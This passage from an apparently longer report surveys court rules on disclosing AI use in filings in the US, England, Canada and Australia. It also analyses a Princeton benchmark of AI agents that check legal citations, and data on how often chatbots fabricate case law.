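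Keyless detectors also need regular updates, because a new model may not use the phrases that made an older model's text detectable. This problem affects watermark detectors less. Under the Code, a provider that replaces its detector must make sure the new one can still find the old marks.

A letting agency that wanted to use a keyless detector could first run it on letters that tenants sent before chatbots became common. Every flag would be false, so the share of letters flagged would give the agency a false positive rate for the kind of letter it receives.

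## Court rules on disclosing AI use

A court can order parties to disclose whether a chatbot drafted a filing, so a judge does not need a watermark detector to find out. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued the first such order in 2023. Paykin (2026) explains in *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* that the order required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had verified the text it produced.

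Courts have since taken four main approaches:

1. Parties must disclose that they used AI.
2. Parties must certify that a person has checked the content.
3. Nobody may use AI to prepare a filing.
4. The court requires no disclosure and relies on existing duties of accuracy.

Many orders combine disclosure with certification.

Counts of these orders are rough. Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* reported 23 orders in February 2024, issued by about 2% of more than 1,600 federal district and magistrate judges. Paykin gives 16% for the same month and attributes it to Law360, but Law360's own figure is more reliable. National Law Review's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) reported that "hundreds of state and federal judges" had issued orders, rules or guidance by November 2025. This later count includes state judges and guidance, so it can't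 be compared with the February 2024 count to calculate a growth rate.

### Rules that require disclosure

Judge Vernon Broderick, a federal judge in New York, added Rule 4(J) to his individual rules on 29 October 2025. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, which tracks AI orders, anyone who uses a generative AI tool "in the preparation of any documents filed with the Court" must disclose it. If the tool drafted any of the text, the party must also certify that they have independently reviewed and verified those parts and that they have complied with Rule 11, the federal rule that makes the person who signs a court paper responsible for its legal and factual basis. Using AI for research does not require a certificate. The rule applies to self-represented parties as well as lawyers, and a party who ignores it risks sanctions or having the document struck out.

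The rule requires disclosure when AI is used in "preparation" and a certificate when it is used in "drafting", which is a narrower term. A tenant who asked a chatbot to put a list of repairs in date order, then wrote the statement unaided, might have to disclose the chatbot but would not need the certificate. Five weeks after the rule took effect, Broderick ordered the parties in *Bonsignore* to list any documents they had prepared with generative AI.

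Other courts ask for more detail. Yeary, a contributor to the Drug and Device Law blog, surveyed orders in April 2026. In the Northern District of Texas, anyone filing a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on its first page under a set heading, and the judge can ask which parts AI helped prepare. Magistrate Judge Kang in California requires parties to name the tools they used for drafting and to keep records of the text involved. His order comes closest to a provenance record because it connects particular passages to a tool, but the record would not identify the source of a claim about the law.

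New York's legislature has considered going further with Assembly Bill 8546. It would require any court paper drafted with generative AI to include a separate affidavit disclosing the AI use and certifying that a human had reviewed the source material and verified the generated content. The bill covers "any paper or file served", which on its face includes papers from self-represented parties. It had not become law when Paykin analysed it in July 2026.

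The bill sets no penalty and assigns no one to enforce it. Someone could face a perjury charge for signing a knowingly false affidavit, but not for leaving the affidavit out. The bill's definition of generative AI is so broad that Paykin thinks it covers grammar checkers, translation software, text recognition and the calendar on a lawyer's phone. A tenant who wrote a statement in Polish and ran it through Google Translate would need an affidavit.

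### Rules that require certification

In May 2026 the Florida state courts for Miami-Dade and Broward counties issued matching orders that required disclosure and certification. Broward's chief judge, Carol-Lisa Phillips, stressed the need for consistency, according to WLRN's *Broward, Miami Dade courts issue order transparency on AI usage* (2026).

The Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's order for Miami-Dade, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), applied when a lawyer or self-represented party used generative AI to draft or generate content for a filing. Routine research on legal platforms was exempt, as was help with grammar, spelling or clarity if the filer had drafted and verified the substance. Otherwise, the filer had to certify that they had verified every citation and all AI-drafted language, including facts and legal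 analysis, and accepted "full responsibility for the contents of this submission". Penalties included striking out the filing, dismissal of the case, fines and contempt proceedings.

The order was not easy to follow. Its paragraph on disclosure referred readers to paragraph 8 for the method, but the required certificate was in paragraph 7.

The two orders lasted less than four weeks in this form. On 28 May, in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), the Supreme Court of Florida changed the rule for all filings. Since 15 June, anyone who signs a filing, with or without a lawyer, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". If that is untrue, the court can reprimand the signer, strike out the document, dismiss the case or order payment of costs, after giving the signer a chance to respond.

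The justices considered the local orders reasonable but objected to the patchwork of rules that resulted. They barred Florida courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements. One circuit had already withdrawn its order by 1 June (Eighteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida, *2026 Admin Order 26-24*, 2026).

Florida's rule applies whether or not anyone used AI, so it needs no definition of AI and no exemptions for spellcheckers. It also requires signers to promise less than the Miami-Dade certificate did, because the new wording covers only legal authorities. For everything else, signers represent that they have read the document and that, as far as they know, there are good grounds to support it.

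The plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, a federal case in Colorado, argued that a standing order requiring such certificates for AI use compelled speech, violated due process and equal protection, and intruded on work-product protection, which covers material prepared for a case. On 17 April 2026 Judge Nina Wang held that these arguments were "without merit". The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) identifies what appears to be the order in question. That order requires every filing to carry a certificate on "the use, or non-use" of generative AI, signed by everyone who helped draft the filing. If they used AI, they must certify that a person reviewed its language for accuracy and that the citations are real.

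Wang gave almost no reasons in the passage the blog quotes, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. The blog's own argument is more persuasive. Courts already make parties state a document's word count, certify that they have sent it to the other side and disclose who funded certain briefs, and such rules generally don't raise free-speech problems. The work-product objection would be stronger against an order to hand over prompts, which could reveal how lawyers planned to argue the case.

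### Rules that forbid AI

Yeary reports that Judge Newman in the Southern District of Ohio prohibits any use of AI in preparing a filing. The ban exempts information from legal and internet search engines and Microsoft's suite of products. Sanctions for a breach include "striking the pleading from the record", financial penalties, contempt and dismissal.

These exceptions are outdated. Many internet search engines now put an AI-written answer above their results, and Microsoft's suite includes Copilot, the chatbot that misdescribed *Qdime* to the judge in *Victoria Place*. A tenant could arguably obey the ban and still file a document containing Copilot's mistakes.

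The Western District of North Carolina similarly requires each filing to include a certificate that nobody used AI for the research behind it, apart from AI built into traditional legal research tools, and that an attorney or paralegal checked every statement and citation. The Illinois Supreme Court expressly permits AI in court proceedings, while the chief justice of the Texas Supreme Court has said that the court will discuss a complete ban, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026).

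### Courts that rely on existing duties

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule requiring filers to certify that they had not used generative AI, or that a human had reviewed and approved all the generated text. Many lawyers objected that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings. In June 2024 the court dropped the proposal and reminded lawyers that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense".

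New York's state courts took a similar position in their interim policy of October 2025. The policy governs judges and court staff, but it also states that lawyers should not have to disclose AI use because their duties "already apply to all submissions, regardless of whether AI tools were used". Part 161, a statewide rule that followed on 1 June 2026, lets lawyers use AI but requires them to ensure that their papers contain no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". Black (2026), in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, describes the rule as binding parties as well as lawyers.

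Penalties in New York come from older rules against frivolous filings. An appeals court used them in January 2026 to sanction a lawyer and a client over 23 fabricated cases. Individual judges can still add their own AI requirements, so these still vary under Part 161, whereas Florida's rule made them uniform.

Some judges have reconsidered their AI orders. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois withdrew his after almost a year because he found it unnecessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Ill. Magistrate Judge Fuentes Talks Pulling Back AI Order*. Paykin, who is sceptical of the New York bill, believes that most of the early federal orders have been withdrawn, narrowed or allowed to lapse. Yeary found many orders still in force in April 2026 and saw courts moving towards requirements that apply at filing. Both could be right, since courts can issue new orders as the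 early ones end.

### England and Wales

No general rule requires parties in the civil courts of England and Wales to disclose AI use. In the leading decision, *Ayinde* (2025), the Divisional Court of the High Court dealt with two cases involving fabricated citations. It decided that lawyers' existing duties to the court, enforced by judges and professional regulators, already covered the problem.

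Lawyers who breach those duties can face serious penalties. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report from an advisory body, lists the powers discussed in *Ayinde*. A court can criticise a lawyer publicly, make the lawyer pay costs, strike out the case, refer the lawyer to a regulator or the police, or start contempt proceedings.

The Upper Tribunal's immigration chamber has had to use this approach repeatedly. In *MS (Professional conduct; AI generated documents) Bangladesh* (2025), a barrister had relied on a case that ChatGPT invented. According to EIN, an immigration law news service, he did not admit this at first and insisted that the case was genuine because ChatGPT had confirmed it. The tribunal found that he had acted without integrity, honesty or competence, but accepted that he had not initially known that such tools could invent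 cases.

A three-judge panel of the Upper Tribunal addressed fictitious citations again in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, decided in November 2025 and published in 2026. The panel wrote that such citations send judges on "a fool's errand" and had increased considerably in the second half of 2025, according to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*. The increase came after *Ayinde*, so strong warnings from a senior court had not stopped the problem in this chamber.

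The tribunal has since changed its claim form for judicial review, the procedure for challenging official decisions. According to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal observes that uploading confidential documents into open source AI tools*, a legal representative must now confirm that every authority cited in the form or attached documents exists, can be found from its citation, and supports the point for which it is cited. A lawyer who signs this falsely should expect a referral to their regulator. The requirement that the authority support the point goes further than Florida's rule and would cover a case like *Qdime*, which was real but did not help the party that cited it.

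The Civil Justice Council published its final report on AI in court documents in October 2026. It recommends no general declaration of AI use for documents in which lawyers set out or argue a case, as long as a named lawyer takes responsibility. The interim report had warned that AI was becoming so integrated into legal software that people might struggle to tell when they had used it, and that declarations could lead to extra questions and delay. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* (2026) reports that the council also rejected a general duty to name the tools used. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) reports that it rejected a requirement to ask the court's permission to use AI.

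Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026) reports that most respondents to the consultation also considered existing duties sufficient for lawyers' drafting. Weightmans is a law firm that took part in the consultation, and firms like it would have had to comply with any new rule.

The proposals treat evidence differently. A witness of fact would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statement, so that the court hears the witness's own words. Experts would have to explain their AI use in enough detail for the other side to test their evidence. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) quotes the council as saying that it is concerned with the result of AI use rather than the tool. That focus may not make it any clearer which uses count as "influencing"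 a statement. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' fears that even routine preparation and research might count.

None of this takes effect until the committee that writes the civil court rules acts on it. Self-represented parties were outside the working group's remit, so the group asked the council and the committee to consider guidance for them urgently. The group's chair, Sir Colin Birss, who is about to become England's most senior civil judge, has suggested a strict page limit on their claims instead. Rose (2026) reports in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* that the limit would help judges struggling with AI-drafted claims. It would shorten these claims, but they could still cite invented cases.

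### Canada and Australia

Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration only when generative AI created or generated content in a document. Paykin notes that the court exempts tools that "merely suggest changes, provide recommendations, or critique" what a person has already written. The example letter would need a declaration if the tenant filed it in that court, but a letter the tenant wrote and a chatbot proofread would not.

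According to the Civil Justice Council's interim report, the Supreme Court of New South Wales requires affidavits and witness statements to state that AI was not used to generate their content. Parties may use AI for written submissions, but the author must verify that the cases, legislation and other authorities cited exist, are accurate and are relevant. England's proposals would treat witness evidence similarly.

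### Arguments for and against disclosure

Disclosure can help a busy court decide which filings to check first. The Civil Justice Council's interim report accepted that a declaration from a self-represented party might at least alert the court to possible errors, although people might ignore the requirement. Disclosure becomes less useful for this purpose as more people use AI. Checking the disclosed filings first is practical if they make up 15 of every 100, but it saves court staff hardly any work if they make up 85. People who forget to disclose their AI use may also have forgotten to check the text for errors.

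Certification can also settle who is at fault. The landlord's lawyers in the Connecticut eviction case blamed AI for changing their brief without their noticing. They could hardly have used that excuse if they had signed a certificate like Miami-Dade's. Yeary advises lawyers to study their opponents' certificates, which they can use to challenge a filing or ask for sanctions. In *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, Benjamin, a Miami-Dade judge, defended an earlier version of that county's order as a way to reinforce lawyers' existing duties of competence and candour.

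Critics reply that the duty to check a document already exists, so a new form is unnecessary. Black calls the Florida and New York rules redundant because reading and checking a document before signing it is a basic part of a lawyer's job. This argument is convincing for lawyers but less so for a tenant who has never heard of a fabricated citation, because a certificate would also warn the tenant just before signing.

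Definitions are a more serious problem for disclosure rules. The lawyer Carolyn Elefant asked the Fifth Circuit whether a lawyer "uses" generative AI when she considers a suggestion and rejects it, or rewrites it and keeps only a few words. Orders that refer to "AI" in general are even vaguer. UNC Law Library points out that legal databases have used AI to rank search results for decades, so a lawyer could use AI without knowing it.

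In *Between hype and fear*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) explains why she has not issued an AI order as a federal magistrate judge in Colorado. She can't judge whether a filing is accurate from knowing that a lawyer used AI, and a certificate may give false assurance. She also worries that such orders make AI look suspect, which might deter small firms and self-represented parties while well-resourced firms carry on using it. Instead, she offers guidance telling people to check their work, protect confidential information and take responsibility for what they submit.

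She sits in the same court as Judge Wang, who upheld the certification order in *Hessert*. Another Colorado judge, John Kane, also requires a certificate, according to Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*. What a self-represented party in Colorado has to sign can therefore depend on which judge gets the case.

For legal authorities, a rule like Florida's seems better on balance than a disclosure rule, because it covers what the court needs to know and doesn't require people to work out whether their software counts as AI. Disclosure makes more sense for witness statements, where the court has a reason to care who chose the words.

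### Whether the rules work

Nobody appears to have published a compliance rate for any of these rules, or compared the number of fabricated citations in courts with and without the rules. The evidence consists of individual cases, most of which became known because something went wrong.

*Perez v. Evans* (2025) shows that disclosure alone is not enough. A self-represented plaintiff stated 17 times in one filing that he was using ChatGPT, and the filing still contained invented citations and quotations. Judge Broderick declined to impose sanctions, partly because the plaintiff had been open about it, but the disclosure did not save anyone the work of finding the errors. Broderick's Rule 4(J), with its certificate, took effect about a month later.

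Four weeks later, Broderick reminded another self-represented plaintiff of the rule because the plaintiff had filed two invented quotations, possibly before the rule took effect.

A disclosure rule depends on lawyers to report their own AI use, and they do not always admit it. In *Ader v. Ader* (2025), the defendants "vehemently" denied using unvetted AI. Their lawyer then opposed a request for sanctions with a brief that contained more fabricated citations, and they eventually admitted that AI had drafted the original filing.

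These cases can't show how often disclosure or certification works, because a judge has no error to report when a party finds an invented case while completing the certificate and deletes it. Counts of known failures are limited in the same way. Damien Charlotin's database listed more than 1,394 cases of AI-fabricated content in filings worldwide by July 2026, but it includes only those that somebody noticed, and the total could rise simply because more people use AI.

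A better test is possible in Florida. Some of its circuits had disclosure orders before 15 June 2026 and others did not, but all of them came under the same rule on that day. Researchers could take a random sample of filings from before and after the change, check every citation, and compare the two groups of circuits.

### The example letter before and after filing

None of these rules applied to the tenant's letter of 12 October, because the tenant sent it to the landlord, not to a court. As a lay person, the tenant was subject only to the general rules on conduct before a claim, which don't penalise an honest mistake about *Penhallow*. The same general rules apply to a landlord who replies without a lawyer.

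A solicitor who wrote the letter would have had stricter duties. The solicitors' code of conduct prohibits misleading the court "or others", and solicitors may put forward only properly arguable statements, in letters as well as in court. An argument based on an invented judgment would fail that test even if the solicitor believed the case was real. Barristers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead anyone. Family Law's *SRA warns solicitors over AI hallucinations and client confidentiality* reports that the solicitors' regulator has also warned about AI hallucinations. But neither code requires a lawyer to tell the landlord that a chatbot drafted the letter.

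If the dispute does not settle, the tenant might copy the letter's five claims into the court papers. The table shows how some of the rules would apply if the county court used them.

| Rule | What the tenant would have to do | Does it cover the invented case in (d)? | Does it cover the outdated law in (e)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current position in England | Sign a statement that the facts are true, and not knowingly mislead the court | Only if the tenant knew it was invented | Only if the tenant knew it was out of date |
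| Judge Broderick's Rule 4(J) | Disclose the chatbot and certify that they have verified the text it drafted | Yes | Yes |
| Florida's Rule 2.515 | Represent that the authorities exist and are accurately cited | Yes | Probably not |
| New York's Part 161 | Review the papers and ensure that they contain nothing fabricated | Yes | Probably not, because the old rule was real |
| Judge Newman's ban | Prepare the papers without AI | Only indirectly | No, because the tenant could copy (e) from an old web page |

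Rule 4(J) covers the most, but only because the chatbot drafted the whole letter. If the tenant had typed (e) from memory, the certificate would not have applied to it. The tenant could also sign any of these statements without looking anything up, since none of the rules requires a copy of the source or the date someone checked it.

An English judge who suspected AI use could still ask about it. The official guidance for judges suggests asking self-represented parties what checks they have made and reminding them that they are responsible for what they put before the court.

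The tenant might instead leave *Penhallow* out of the claim form but attach the original letter to prove that they wrote to the landlord first. The Upper Tribunal's new wording covers attached documents, so a solicitor who did this there would have to vouch for every case in the letter. The county court form has no equivalent, so the tenant could submit the letter to a judge without anyone confirming that *Penhallow* exists.

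## Checking legal citations by machine

A party can sign a certificate without looking anything up, which leaves the other side or the judge to find the errors. Software can take over part of that work. A full check of one case citation has six steps:

1. Find the citation in the text.
2. Look it up in a database of judgments.
3. Compare the case name in the text with the name in the database.
4. Find the exact page or paragraph cited, which lawyers call the pincite.
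5. Compare any quotation with the judgment, word for word.
6. Decide whether the judgment supports the point for which the writer cites it.

The first three steps need only a good list of cases. The other three need the full text of the judgment, and the last also needs a human or machine reader who can follow the argument.

### Looking up the case

CourtListener, a free database of US judgments, offers one of the best-documented lookup tools. An American citation usually gives a volume, a series of law reports and a first page, so "576 U.S. 644" means page 644 of volume 576 of the United States Reports. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, published by the non-profit that runs CourtListener, describes a service that finds every such reference in a block of text and looks it up among about 18.1 million citations. The main results are:

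- **200:** the citation matches a case in the database.
- **300:** it matches more than one case. "1 H. 150", for example, could refer to old reports from Ohio or Hawaii.
- **400:** it looks like a citation but names no known series, as in "33 Umbrella 422".
- **404:** it has a valid form, but the database has no matching case.

A reference can return a result of 200 and still belong to a different case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", where the reference is real but leads to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The service returns the details of the case it found, but the user or another program has to compare the names.

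A 404 doesn't prove that a case is invented either. In LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), a journalist tested a commercial checker that relies on CourtListener. It caught the citations the journalist had made up, but it also rejected several real ones. Some had only a reference number from Westlaw, a subscription database, and others were rejected because the brief had abbreviated a party's name. The real cases with Westlaw numbers produced the same error message as the invented ones.

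Another limitation of the public version of the lookup is that it checks only the first citation it finds when someone pastes in a whole letter, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Developers can check a whole document through the service described above, and people who use an AI assistant for research can connect it to CourtListener.

Searching the web for a case name is a less strict check, and can make an invented case look real. Judges often quote false citations when they criticise a party for using them, so the names of invented cases now appear in genuine judgments. Someone who sees the name in a search result and doesn't open the judgment could conclude that the case exists. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how the commercial databases represent these false citations.

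### Five kinds of error

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson at Princeton built a collection of 1,300 short texts to measure how well AI performs the whole check. The texts test for five types of error, which the researchers identified by reading court decisions about false citations.

The researchers drew 1,000 of the texts from 245 briefs that lawyers had filed in US federal appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were common. They split the briefs into 5,648 excerpts, sampled 1,000 and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 texts came from an earlier study in which language models were asked to state the main holding of a real case. The researchers checked all 300 against Westlaw and found only 42 correct.

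| Error | How it got into the texts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Researchers used a made-up series of reports and random numbers | 158 |
| Case name mismatch | They swapped the name or reference for that of another real case | 189 |
| Incorrect pincite | They changed the page to an earlier one in the same judgment | 177 |
| Verbatim misquote | They replaced one or two words with synonyms | 167 |
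| Content misrepresentation | They changed the stated legal point, or a language model had got it wrong | 416 |

In total, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations contained an error, or about one in four.

Some of these planted errors are easier to find than real ones. A planted non-existent citation names a series of reports that has never existed, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", whereas a chatbot can easily combine a real series with plausible numbers. The planted misquotes are probably harder to find than usual, because a synonym in an otherwise accurate quotation is harder to notice than a sentence the judge never wrote. Liu and colleagues consider real citations at least as hard to check as this collection.

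### How the agent works

The researchers gave each language model a set of tools and let it work as an agent, which could take one action, look at the result and choose the next. The eight possible actions were looking up a citation in CourtListener, searching CourtListener by keyword, searching the web, opening a judgment, searching within it, reading selected lines, taking notes and reasoning about what to do next.

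The agent also kept a written record of every citation, quotation and legal point in the excerpt. After each action, it updated the record, marking each item as correct, hallucinated or pending. It could take at most 30 actions per excerpt.

One excerpt cited *Walters v. Benedict College* by its Westlaw number. OpenAI's GPT-5 looked up the number in CourtListener and got a "not found" result. It then searched the web and found a document from another federal court that cited *Walters* with the same number. A search of Google Scholar returned nothing, but GPT-5 correctly concluded that the case was real and missing from the free databases. A careful person might do the same, but this method relies on other people's citations, so an invented case that several lawyers had copied from each other could also pass.

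In another excerpt, GPT-5 found both quotations in CourtListener's copy of a Supreme Court decision, but the copy had no page numbers. GPT-5 confirmed the quotations and left the pincite pending instead of calling it wrong.

### How many errors the agents found

Recall is the share of errors that a checker finds. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. F1 combines the two into one score, which is high only if both are high. The researchers kept 390 of the 1,300 texts for the final test, with these results for three of the six agents:

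| Measure | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, non-existent citations | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Recall, name mismatches | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Recall, pincites | 53% | 19% | 4% |
| Recall, misquotes | 95% | 79% | 72% |
| Recall, misrepresentations | 83% | 60% | 66% |
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 66.9% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 16.9% | 76.1% |
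| F1 | 55.0% | 27.0% | 68.8% |

The summary at the start of the paper gives GPT-5's recall and F1 but not its precision. All three come from the same run, as the formula for F1 confirms:

2 × 40.8 × 84.4 ÷ (40.8 + 84.4) = 55.0

About six in ten of GPT-5's flags were therefore false alarms. The best F1 reported in the paper's conclusion, 68.8%, came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which searched in its own way instead of using the researchers' system. It missed more than a third of the errors, but about three-quarters of its flags were correct.

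Giving a model tools does not always help. It did help GPT-5, which found only 58.2% of the errors without them and was slightly less precise. Gemini 2.5 Flash also found more errors with tools, but it raised so many more false alarms that its F1 fell from 32.0% to 27.0%.

The perfect scores are based on small samples. The percentages imply that the test contained 314 errors, of which only 31 were non-existent citations. A checker that missed one in eleven of these citations on average would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 31.

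Incorrect pincites were the hardest type of error for five of the six agents to find, mainly because many free copies of US judgments leave out the official page numbers. About a fifth of the judgments that the agents opened had no page numbers or no usable text at all. The results also seem to depend on the set-up. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post by the same researchers about an earlier version of the study, reported that GPT-5 had found only 18.2% of incorrect pincites. Claude Code's 3.6% appears with a margin of 14 percentage points, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint. The 3.6% fits the agent's overall recall, which would be several points higher if it had found a third of the incorrect pincites. Checking pincites should be easier in England, where modern judgments have numbered paragraphs.

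GPT-5 missed 49 errors. In 18 cases it reached the limit of 30 actions, often after repeating a search that had already failed. In another 15 it made a basic mistake, such as stopping early or giving its answer in the wrong format. Better software around the same model could prevent many of these failures.

### False alarms

From the same figures, GPT-5 raised about 385 false alarms across the 390 texts, or roughly one per text. Claude Code raised about 60.

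The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%. Gaps in the database are a serious problem for weaker models, but they explain only 33 of GPT-5's false alarms.

A few apparent false alarms were real errors. The agents found more than ten mistakes by the original lawyers, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659" and "Fuentes v. Shervin" for "Fuentes v. Shevin". The researchers corrected their answer key to count these as errors.

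Precision would probably be lower in ordinary use, because most documents contain a smaller share of bad citations than the test did. Suppose a brief has 100 citations, five of them wrong, and the agents perform as they did in the test. GPT-5 would find about four of the five but also raise about 36 false alarms. Claude Code would find about three and raise about six false alarms. These figures are rough because an agent can flag two parts of the same citation, but they show why nobody should treat a flag as proof. A lawyer can open the cases that Claude Code flagged by mistake and dismiss the warnings, but a tenant without access to Westlaw might delete a good authority.

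Long briefs are also difficult to check. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 actions per excerpt, and excerpts contained an average of 3.5 citations, so it took more than four actions per citation. The longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000 citations, and checking them all at that rate would take more than 4,000 actions.

### Tools in use

None of the five error types covers a real case that a later court or statute has overturned. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that records how later decisions have treated each case. Commercial citators have existed for decades but require a paid subscription. According to Hicks, Free Law Project is building a free one and testing it on examples of good and bad law that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped to prepare.

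Companies also sell checkers for whole documents. The ABA Journal describes BriefCatch RealityCheck, which works inside Microsoft Word and combines a database lookup with AI analysis of quotations and holdings, and CaseRead, which screens up to 50,000 characters of pasted text for invented cases. Damien Charlotin, who runs the database of AI errors in filings, developed a checker called PelAIkan. Independent accuracy figures for these products are hard to find. LawNext tested CiteCheck AI independently, but that was one journalist's trial.

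Two master's students at Georgia Tech have built an open-source checker that looks for invented cases and for cases that do not support the text. They tried it on 26 real court filings with false citations, which usefully complements Princeton's test with planted errors. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reports that the tool takes about eight minutes per document, but not how many of the false citations it found. The students have released their test data, so others can measure its detection rate.

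Better measurements exist for legal research tools, which answer questions instead of checking a finished document. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, 2025) found that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered accurately 42% of the time. UNC Law Library summarises the study's error rates for such tools as 17% to 33%. An error could be a false statement or a source that did not support the answer, so these are not rates of invented cases. The products have changed since the study. Still, a tenant's solicitor should not assume that an answer is safe because it came from a legal database. Charlotin's list includes an April 2026 New York decision about seven fabricated cases, with LexisNexis named as the AI tool.

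Some courts have started to use software that includes a citation check. Hoodline (2026) reports that the Los Angeles court has partnered with Learned Hand, which makes AI tools for judges and also has a contract with the Michigan Supreme Court. These tools help judges who are already working on a case. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts also screen documents at or before filing. They point out that Los Angeles County already has AI tools, developed with Stanford, that check for defects in requests for default judgment, which are made when the other side has not responded.

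Screening at filing would work best for catching non-existent citations, because looking up a case takes little effort and the agents found nearly all of them. If the screening tool had a false-alarm rate like GPT-5's, a court that rejected every flagged document would turn away many people who had cited real cases correctly. Asking the filer for a copy of the case would do less harm.

### How often chatbots invent cases

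The Princeton researchers also tested whether newer models invent fewer cases. They took real filings with fabricated citations, worked out prompts that could have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models released between late 2023 and late 2025. Each model had been the default for free users. The models produced over 8,000 case citations. The researchers counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference did not match.

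GPT-3.5 models fabricated around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, that rise would increase the chance of at least one fabrication in a ten-citation document from about 12% to 49%. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, so the real increase may be smaller.

The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, and its median case had more than 500 later citations, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o model. An obscure case may suit the dispute better, but it is harder to check.

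Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem will not correct itself as models improve. Their experiment only weakly supports such a general claim. It covers one company's free models, the newest about a year old, and GPT-5.1 did far better than GPT-3.5. The prompts also told the models to cite cases and came from filings that already contained errors, so the rates may be higher than for an average request.

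Their second piece of evidence is a graph of more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, drawn from their own research and other datasets, including Charlotin's. The graph is cumulative, so it cannot go down.

Charlotin's more recent figures, by contrast, show a decline. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. The quarterly numbers for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

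Part of the fall may be due to a delay in finding cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in the database at the end of December 2025. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the new total leaves 944 for earlier years, so Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older cases since then. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. But the fourth quarter was more than half over by 23 November, and at the same pace it would end at about 200. Delay alone may not explain such a large drop.

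Charlotin's database counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated errors, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. It does not cover private letters. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. For the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) discusses what that number can show. Most of the people in Charlotin's cases had no lawyer, but Hicks notes that more than 800 cases involved one. Some cases concern housing. In April 2026, a tribunal in British Columbia ignored a self-represented party's argument that relied on an invented case, in a dispute with the owners' association of a shared building.

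The type of error may also be changing. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). The closest thing to a test of current models, run by the legal AI company Harvey, supports this. The models wrote briefs using real case law and court records, and Hicks reports that even the strongest sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside, dropped good arguments or conceded points unnecessarily. Her article gives no rates, so the result can't be compared with the 6.57% for GPT-5.1. But if invented cases are becoming rarer and these other mistakes are not, a simple lookup will catch a shrinking share of the errors.

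### The example letter, step by step

CourtListener's service would find nothing to check in the tenant's letter. Claim (d) gives a case name, a court and a year, but the service looks for a volume, a series and a page. It also ignores statutes, and its database covers US law. It would return an empty list because it found no citations, but a hurried user could easily think that the citations had passed the check.

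A checker built for English law would need to recognise section numbers and case names without references. It could then search a database of English judgments for *Penhallow v Marsh Lettings Ltd* and find no match. This would be good evidence that the case does not exist, since a High Court judgment from 2021 is much more likely to be online than a county court decision. If the chatbot had added a reference, the checker would find either nothing there or a case with different parties.

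Comparing names also helps when the cited case is real. Assethold's side cited *Gala Unity* with a false reference, and the judge in *Blackstock Road* called the case invented. A checker that searched by reference alone could have made the same mistake, while one that also searched by name could have reported a real case with the wrong reference.

For the whole letter, the difference between checking that a source exists and reading it looks like this:

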